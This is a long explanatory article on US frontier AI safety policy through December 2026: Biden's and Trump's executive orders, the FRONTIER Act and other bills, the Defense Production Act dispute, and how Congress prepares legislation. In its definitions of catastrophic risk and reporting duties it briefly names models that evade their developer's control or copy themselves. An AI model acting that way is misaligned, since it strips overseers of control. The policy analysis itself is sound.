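# Obstacles to passing national AI safety laws after executive orders

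## Executive orders, statutes and the path of a bill

Governments have mostly responded to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence with executive orders and voluntary agreements, and have then asked their legislatures for a law. In the United States, President Joe Biden signed an order on AI oversight in October 2023, and his administration called on lawmakers to develop follow-up policies. President Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in January 2025, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by WFTV, and has since signed AI orders of a different kind. As of December 5, 2026, Congress has not passed a statute that sets safety duties for the companies building the most capable models.

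### Frontier models and frontier safety statutes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators need a more precise threshold that companies can check their models against, and drafters in Washington have set it in different places. The leading House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A Senate bill that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal unveiled in autumn 2025 has the same threshold, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

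Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would apply to a system that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Under Trump's order of June 2, 2026, the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their ability in cyber operations.

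A frontier safety statute is a law that places binding duties on the developers of such models to assess, reduce or report catastrophic risks. "Catastrophic" has a number attached too. In the FRONTIER Act it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

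- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Some states already have frontier AI safety laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the ones the federal bill was aimed at.

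Most AI legislation covers subjects other than catastrophic risk. Deepfake laws punish people who make or spread fake images, and child-safety laws govern services that minors use. Export controls determine who may sell chips to whom, and rules on government use of AI apply to government agencies. A developer could comply with all of these without ever testing whether its model helps people build weapons. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, made a similar distinction at a Washington panel on December 1, 2026. He said states should keep responsibility for children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

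Not every "AI bill" concerns the safety of AI models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) covers frontier model safety alongside data centers, cybersecurity and workers' welfare. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a bipartisan overhaul of federal permitting that touches AI but does not regulate what a model may do. According to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, federal regulators will require new data centers to have plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own power sources.

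### How an order differs from a statute

An executive order is a written directive from a president to federal agencies, while a statute is a law passed by a legislature. They differ in legal force, how long they last and what happens to someone who ignores them.

According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), a valid executive order has the force of law, but only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president the power to issue it, and the president cannot use it to spend more than Congress has appropriated. An order therefore binds private firms only as far as some earlier statute allows.

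Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), sets up a voluntary framework through which AI developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes mandatory licensing. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted on the day of the signing that any regulation of the technology would have to come from Congress.

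The advantage of an executive order is speed. Under the usual procedure, which President John F. Kennedy established in 1962, a draft goes through the White House budget office and the Justice Department before reaching the president's desk. Richards (2021) writes in *Executive Orders* that presidents have skipped even this procedure without legal consequence.

An executive order is easy to sign, but the next president can undo it just as quickly. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this with a rule that made federal contractors tell employees they did not have to join a union. George H. W. Bush ordered it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Biden's AI order lasted about fifteen months. A later president cannot repeal a statute without Congress, and Richards points out that Congress can make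 an order as lasting as a statute by writing it into law.

A developer would notice the difference most in enforcement. A company that stays out of the June 2026 framework faces no penalty under the order. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a large developer that failed to publish and follow a safety framework would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general or participating state attorneys general could sue for it.

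A voluntary agreement has less legal force than an executive order or a statute. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that focused largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) adds that the accord left future regulation possible.

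### From draft to signature

The stages below are the standard ones in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), which notes that many bills do not go through them in order. The FRONTIER Act has been through the first few.

Members of Congress and their staff usually draft a bill with help from each chamber's nonpartisan lawyers. Sponsors sometimes publish a discussion draft for comment before formally introducing the bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan did so in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state AI laws for three years. The draft's first title dealt with frontier models and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body known as the AI Safety Institute until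 2025. Scott Peters, a sponsor of the narrower bill that followed, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that comments from researchers and advocacy groups helped shape it.

Presidents may suggest legislation, but only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, and members sometimes do so at a president's request. The bill gets a number when it is introduced (the FRONTIER Act became H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026). If it doesn't become law by the end of that two-year Congress, its sponsors must start again.

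The chamber then refers the bill to a committee of jurisdiction, the standing committee that handles the subject and can approve the bill for a vote of the whole chamber. The House may send a bill to several committees, with one in the lead, while the Senate nearly always picks a single committee. H.R. 9925 went to Energy and Commerce and also to Science, Space, and Technology. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action.

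Most bills stop in committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair decides which get attention. The chair may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and other witnesses give their views, but this step is optional. To advance, a bill normally needs a markup, the meeting at which the committee amends the bill and votes on whether to report it to the chamber. Committees rarely schedule a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote, so a markup date is much better evidence than a hearing that a bill is advancing.

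A bill reported by a committee goes on a calendar but may never get a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide what reaches the floor. They can use a fast procedure that allows no amendments and needs a two-thirds vote, or have the Rules Committee set terms for considering the bill, which then needs only a simple majority. Senate leaders have weaker tools. They can call up a bill at once if no senator objects. Otherwise they face the filibuster, under which most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate.

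Both chambers must then pass identical text. Often the second chamber accepts the first one's bill. If it does not, the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise, and each chamber votes on the result. The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber and is rare, so in practice sponsors have to accommodate the president well before the bill reaches the White House.

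Members of Congress can speed a measure's passage by attaching it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can hardly fail to pass, such as the annual defense authorization (NDAA). In early December 2026, three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China were taking this route. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to include them in the final defense package. In 2025, Congress dropped a similar measure from the annual defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

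Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, comes up at nearly every stage. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, and a federal ceiling displaces stricter ones too. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from adding new duties for AI developers in the areas it covers. On November 19, 2026, Trahan published an outline that would turn this restriction into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

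### Orders and bills, October 2023 to December 2026

The table includes the permitting law and the chip bills, which fall outside frontier safety, because they show what Congress was able to advance. The moratorium in the third row was a proposed ten-year ban on states regulating AI.

| Date | Order or attempt | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Biden's order on AI oversight | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | WFTV |
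| 2024 | Senate working group report seeking at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards | Little action in Congress since | WFTV |
| July 1, 2025 | Moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Broadband Breakfast |
| Autumn 2025 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Not enacted | LegisLetter |
| Dec 11, 2025 | Order 14365, creating a task force to challenge state AI laws | No preemption statute followed | Broadband Breakfast |
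| Mar 20, 2026 | White House framework for a national AI law | Not enacted | Broadband Breakfast |
| June 2, 2026 | Order 14409, on testing models before release | Voluntary for developers | White House |
| June 4, 2026 | Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Led to the FRONTIER Act | Roll Call |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Not enacted; Trahan is rewriting it | LegiScan |
| July 23, 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | In House Homeland Security Committee | Broadband Breakfast |
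| Sept 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | Not enacted | Crowell & Moring |
| Sept 2026 | Accord between Trump and AI company heads | Voluntary | Associated Press |
| Dec 3, 2026 | Permitting law with data-center power rules | Signed | Associated Press |
| Dec 3, 2026 | Chip-export bills cleared for the defense package | Awaiting final passage | Eastland |

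In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that a safety bill from Hawley and the Sanders ban were before the Senate, that Republican John Kennedy was about to introduce a kill switch bill, and that there was no timetable for a vote on any of them. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the midterm elections "essentially shut".

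The elections then changed which party will hold the committee chairs. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They take over in January 2027, when every bill still pending from the present Congress lapses. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants Congress to pass it before then, in the lame-duck session.

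As of this month, several bills and drafts on frontier AI are circulating, some of them bipartisan, but lawmakers have not settled on the main ideas a final law would contain. The Associated Press reported on December 4 that they also have not agreed on preemption or on whether the Senate should create a new committee for AI. One proposal is for a select committee, a panel set up for a single subject, which can often investigate but not send bills to the floor. Trump can still veto bills in the new Congress, and he has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation.

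The following sections cover the steps in order, starting with the executive order, for readers who want to pass a bill or evaluate one.

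## What an executive order can require, and why presidents then ask for a law

An executive order can bind a private AI developer only if the president can claim a power to do so under a statute or the Constitution.

### Justice Jackson's test

American courts judge these claims with a test from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1952. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman had ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Court ruled six to three that he could not. Justice Robert Jackson voted with the majority but wrote a separate opinion, and later courts have leaned on it more than on the main one. Jackson sorted presidential actions by what Congress had already done about the subject:

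- **Congress has authorized the action**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest, because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate.
- **Congress has been silent.** The president has only the powers of the office, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where it may be unclear which branch is in charge. Circumstances tend to decide these cases.
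- **Congress opposes the action**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its lowest, and a court can uphold the action only by finding that Congress had no say in the matter.

Jackson held that Congress had opposed Truman's seizure. Congress had passed several laws on taking over private property, and Truman had followed none of them. One was the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose conditions the government admitted it had not met. In 2023, President Biden used the same Act to impose reporting requirements on AI developers.

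### What Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023. The order was almost 20,000 words long, and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the nonprofit Abundance Institute, counted 136 separate reports, guidance documents, proposed rules and other tasks in it. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he objected to much of the order but accepted that the president could issue many of these instructions, because they told agencies to gather information or manage their own use of AI.

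Section 4.2 was different because it reached private companies. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. Companies had to report, on an ongoing basis:

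- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response

Anyone who acquired or built a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

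The order set thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster was covered if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

All of these were duties to report. Section 4.2 set no minimum level of safety and gave Commerce no power to delay a release, so a company whose model did badly in testing could comply by disclosing the results and still release the model. Biden described the section more ambitiously in the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), saying he would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. Section 4.2, unlike a licensing law, did not require that proof.

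The section also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person using their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Biden relied here on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over cyberattacks, first declared in 2015. That Act concerns threats from abroad, so it gives a president little power over an American company training a model at home.

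### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets presidents influence industry for national defense. They have mostly used it to make companies fill government contracts first and to pay for extra factory capacity. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump used it to have General Motors and other companies make ventilators.

Order 14110 mentioned the Defense Production Act without specifying which part of it authorized section 4.2. Supporters and critics agree that the most likely basis is section 705, which lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that Commerce has mostly used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defense. It last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

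Chilson gave a House subcommittee three reasons why the Act could not support section 4.2. First, the Act exists to increase production, but the new duties would produce only paperwork and discourage companies from building large models. Second, the Act grants emergency powers, but the order named no emergency and set no end date for the reporting. Third, the Constitution gives the job of making laws to Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it at the time. Chilson argued that a president could not act ahead of Congress by referring generally to an old statute.

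In Jackson's terms, Chilson was arguing that Congress had not authorized the order and that the president was intruding on a subject Congress had taken up. The second claim is fairly weak, because pending bills show interest in a subject but no decision about it. In Truman's case, Congress had considered in 1947 whether to give presidents the power to seize plants during strikes and had decided against it.

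Bullock and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Law & AI, found the objections about production and emergencies "legally dubious". Section 705 does not require an emergency. At most, the information must relate to national defense, which Congress has defined to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. They also see safety testing as an ordinary part of making a complex product. In 2018, Commerce used section 705 to study the supply chain of the C-17 military transport plane, and more than ten pages of the resulting report covered physical security and cybersecurity.

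They were less comfortable with how far Biden had stretched section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Earlier surveys covered an industry at one point in time, but his had no end date. President George H. W. Bush had already complained in 1992 that using the section to collect data from companies in peacetime intruded on their owners and workers.

A narrower objection came from Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, Mehra (2025) accepted that section 705 was a plausible basis but stressed that it covers only information needed to carry out the Act. Mehra thought Biden's concerns, such as bias, job losses and unethical development, had too little to do with defense. But the passages Mehra quotes to support this come from the order's opening statements of purpose. The information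 requested in section 4.2 concerned biological weapons, software exploits and models that might copy themselves, which are much closer to defense.

Mehra's other argument, which is harder to answer, rests on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts hesitate to read an old or general statute as granting a power of great economic or political importance unless Congress clearly meant to grant it. The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine to federal agencies, and Mehra thought the Court could extend it to executive orders that delegate work to them. Costly, permanent reporting duties for a whole industry, based on one section of a Korean War statute, would be a natural target for such a challenge.

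Even so, Mehra believed a president could lawfully use the Act for AI. The order would need a concrete link to defense capabilities, a specific threat and measures that meet a tangible defense need. An order requiring developers to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries might survive a court challenge, partly because courts defer more to presidents on foreign affairs. Mehra and the Institute for Law & AI therefore disagree partly about drafting, but both think a president could demand some information from AI companies.

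The Biden administration defended the requirement in section 4.2 as only a way to collect information. In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it as a "survey" in which companies would share their safety data for the department to review. This is probably the best legal argument for section 4.2, but it also limits what a president can do with the section. If section 705 only lets the government collect information, the government can learn that a model is dangerous and still have no authority under it to stop the model's release.

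As written, other parts of the Act go further. Title I lets the president allocate materials and services, and Bullock and colleagues discussed whether the government could use it to reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions. They considered this unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and none has ever used it to restrain an industry. Their short answer was also that a president could not license frontier models under existing law.

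The courts never settled the dispute. Commerce said it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024, but nobody had sued by July of that year. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In another order three days later, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, he told officials to immediately review every policy, regulation and other action taken under the revoked order, which put the agencies' work at risk too.

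The Defense Production Act appears to still be in force. Congress's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, but a year later Trump was still reassigning powers under the Act among department heads, in the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). As long as the Act remains in force, a later president could try a version of section 4.2 again.

### Order 14409: access by consent

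The Trump administration returned to frontier models in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Its plans became less strict with each draft. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes an early, unsigned version that would have required vetting before release. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials publicly compared their idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. By May the draft was voluntary, ruled out licensing and gave the government 90 days of access to a model.

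Trump was due to sign that version on May 21 but dropped it a few hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR attributes the reversal to reported objections from David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

On June 2 Trump privately signed a version of the order that cut the review from 90 days to 30. Section 3 sets up the voluntary framework and the classified cyber tests that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models the framework covers. Developers may also ask the government whether a model qualifies and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the review comes before the release to those partners.

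Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing, so an agency cannot cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing system. Congress could still create one. A later president could drop the disclaimer but would still need a statute to license anyone.

The binding instructions in Order 14409 go to federal officials, who must strengthen the government's own cyber defenses, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under criminal laws that already exist. Because the order claims no power over developers, they have little to challenge in court under Jackson's test. The order also calls for measuring only cyber skills, whereas under Biden's order the government also asked companies about biological weapons and self-replication.

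Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that taking part in the voluntary framework may be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. The government is also a large customer. Shortly before Anthropic released the Mythos preview, the Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. A president can therefore hurt a developer without a new statute, but this pressure works best on companies that want government business, and it gives them no published safety standard to meet.

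### The August framework, the September accord and the October task force

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the order's 60-day deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that it was complete. The White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others the next day. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it.

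Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people familiar with the talks. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, though one source said it doesn't clearly define either phrase. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in a high-security environment, and the company's employees may have limited access to them. The framework doesn't seem to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it would exclude the Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington.

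The text of the voluntary framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook known only to tech companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, also objected, seeing a "de facto licensing regime" taking shape in private. Both complaints arose because officials could settle a voluntary framework in a meeting, without the debate and publication that a statute would have required in Congress.

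The next step was public but even less specific. On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The accord does not specify a common auditor or a testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

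Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

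A president could strengthen voluntary agreements among AI companies without going to Congress. Competitors who agree on safety standards, or on a slower pace of development, may fear breaking antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements that help national defense, and gives companies a defense if they face antitrust suits for carrying them out. Bullock and colleagues thought this could support joint safety research and even an agreed pace for larger training runs. Companies could still refuse to join.

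On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders as Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that the group has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. It will also examine how companies report AI-related hacks and how the government could better use its existing powers to respond.

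El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that nothing published in the days after the announcement let the task force enforce the accord. Clayton said the task force would consider what Congress could do. So four months after the June order, the administration had a secret review process, a one-page pledge and a study group, and a frontier developer could still legally decline to take part in any of them.

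### What the two presidents asked Congress for

At the ceremony for Order 14110, Biden said, "We still need Congress to act," and he planned to meet Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and a bipartisan group the next day. But his specific requests concerned privacy. He wanted Congress to stop technology companies from collecting children's and teenagers' data, to ban advertising targeted at children and to limit the collection of personal data generally. He did not ask Congress to make section 4.2 permanent or to give an agency power over frontier models.

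The closest thing to such a plan was a report that the order required for the president, not for Congress. Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on AI models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend how to regulate or oversee them.

Trump's request was more formal. Order 14365 of December 2025, best known for its attack on state AI laws, also directed two White House advisers to recommend legislation, as Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) explains. The White House published their recommendations on March 20, 2026, and said it looked forward to advancing bills with Congress in the next few months, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

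The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes 27 main recommendations, on subjects from child safety and electricity bills to copyright and job training. Only one mentions frontier models. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand these models and to plan for any concerns, including by consulting developers. It would not require developers to test or publish anything, or to report accidents. Another recommends against any new federal rulemaking body for AI, in favor of existing regulators and industry-led standards.

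In the framework, the White House asked Congress to impose legal duties in some areas, but it did not ask for regulation of frontier models. It wanted Congress to require features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm on AI services that minors are likely to use. It also asked for faster data center permits and protection for household electricity customers, and the permitting law that Trump signed on December 3 covers both subjects.

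### Why a president would want a statute

Existing law lets a president collect information, restrict exports and set conditions on federal contracts, but not run a full licensing system. People who call for a frontier safety statute usually start with this gap. It is a good argument for a statute, but it explains little about what Biden or Trump requested. Biden used the power to collect information and then asked for privacy law. Trump disclaimed any licensing power in June 2026. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports his arguments that a slowdown could help Chinese companies and that law enforcement can handle misuse of AI.

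Durability was a stronger reason for Biden to want a law, given how quickly Trump undid his order. It may matter to Trump too, because Democrats are about to control Congress and a different president will take office in 2029. A president who wants to keep future regulation light can ask for a statute that does so. Presidents who call for "an AI law" may therefore want to make different rules permanent.

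Presidents also ask for laws because they need money. Order 14409 directed the White House budget director to find out whether existing grant programs had money that could go toward detecting vulnerabilities with AI, but it could not create a new fund. The March recommendations include a request to Congress for grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI. Likewise, a president can assign work to a testing agency but cannot give it a larger budget.

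The best-documented reason presidents ask for a law is to override state AI laws. An executive order with no statute behind it cannot cancel a state's law, so a president who wants one national standard needs Congress. The March framework devotes a part to this and says that states should not regulate AI development. If Congress overrode state laws without adding federal duties to replace them, developers would have fewer safety obligations than they have today.

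A president may also want to pass responsibility to Congress. Asking for a law shows concern, and if nothing passes, lawmakers share the blame. This motive is hard to prove. Biden's request for action on AI was vague about frontier models, and the March framework contains no bill text. That could mean a president didn't much mind whether Congress passed a law, or only that he was leaving the drafting to Congress, which normally does it. A specific proposal, followed by White House staff negotiating over it with the committees, would be a better sign of serious intent.

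### Whether orders speed up legislation or replace it

An order can do some of the preparatory work for a statute. For example, Biden's 2023 order used a 10^26 threshold, and although Trump revoked the order in 2025, the same number appears in both the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. Orders also create offices and procedures that Congress can later make mandatory. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls Order 14409 "voluntary in form" but notes the institutional arrangements it sets up, including the NSA's benchmarks. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the order's framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

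A weak order can also give a bill's sponsors an argument for it. When the White House kept the August framework secret, Lori Trahan said that oversight of AI belonged in a civilian agency that people could see and question, which is what the FRONTIER Act would provide. But the order did not produce that bill. Trahan and Jay Obernolte published their earlier discussion draft two days after Trump signed Order 14409, so they must have been working on it well before.

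Orders may also take pressure off Congress. Mehra observed in January 2025 that lawmakers had introduced more than 120 AI bills and passed only a handful, mostly as parts of larger packages that promoted research. Mehra expected this record to push presidents toward executive action as a "faster workaround". Once a workaround exists, a hesitant member of Congress can say that somebody is already dealing with the problem, and can now point to Trump's accord as evidence. Some AI executives asked Washington for regulation in the weeks around the signing, and Trump ruled it out.

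An ambitious order can cause a different problem by shifting the argument to the president's authority. The hearing at which Chilson testified was titled "White House Overreach on AI", and twenty state attorneys general wrote to the administration objecting to section 4.2. Someone who thought frontier models were dangerous could still have agreed with them that Congress had not authorized the reporting rules. A bill with the same rules would have avoided that objection, but Biden did not propose one.

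The record is too short to show which effect is larger. Congress passed no frontier safety statute in the fifteen months that Biden's order was in force, or in the sixteen months between its revocation and Order 14409, when there was no comparable order. This suggests that the main obstacles are in Congress itself. Orders seem to influence what a bill contains more than whether it passes.

The task force's recommendations should be due around the beginning of February 2027, about a month after the new Congress convenes. If the task force asks for a specific new power over developers, such as the power to require incident reports, sponsors will have a White House request that neither Biden's speech nor the March framework gave them. If it relies on existing authorities, committees will have to write such requirements without a request from the president.

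## Briefings, working groups and caucuses: how legislators prepare

Before Congress can write a law on frontier AI, enough of its members have to understand the subject. Much of their learning happens outside the committees, in briefings and informal groups of five kinds:

| Body | Who creates it | Who takes part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Any member who invites colleagues | Members, staff and outside experts | Better-informed members, usually with no public document |
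| Classified briefing | Chamber leaders, with the administration's help | Members and national security officials | Knowledge that members cannot repeat in public |
| Informal working group | Members who agree to work together | Usually a few members, often from both parties | A report or a joint bill |
| Leadership task force | The leaders of the chamber | Members the leaders choose | A report with recommendations |
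| Caucus | Members who share an interest | Any member who joins | Briefings, endorsements and ideas for bills |

None of these bodies can send a bill to the floor. A committee of jurisdiction normally does that. Their members can still introduce bills as individual lawmakers, and several have.

### The Senate working group of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader, formed the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They explained in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they wanted to add to the committees' work because AI did not fit neatly under any one committee.

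The group started with three briefings for senators only. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*, Schumer described them as the first on AI for the whole Senate. About 70 senators attended the classified briefing on July 11, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. Officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House gave that briefing.

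Senators held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, all closed to the press and the public. More than 150 experts took part. Any senator could attend, and the four organizers moderated. One forum covered safeguards against AI risks, and the others covered topics such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security. On the day of the first forum, AP's *Tech titans have 'a very civilized discussion' with senators on artificial intelligence* reported that senators were looking for a way to pass bipartisan legislation within a year.

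The group listed 31 participants for the first forum. Fifteen worked for technology companies at the time, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, the former heads of Microsoft and Google, also attended. Three participants led labor organizations, and only one, Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, came from a university. Other forums had a different balance. At the workforce forum, five of the 15 participants came from unions and four from companies.

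The group published its 31-page roadmap in May 2024. The senators' most specific request was for federal spending on AI innovation outside defense to reach at least $32 billion a year. The Associated Press story carried by WFTV reports that sum as a three-year total, but the roadmap and IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* both give it as an annual figure.

The senators were much less specific about safety. They encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards", which would let industry set the standards. They asked the committees to develop a framework for deciding when the government should require testing before release, but did not propose such a requirement. They also asked the committees to better define artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks), estimate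 how likely it was and work out how dangerous it would be.

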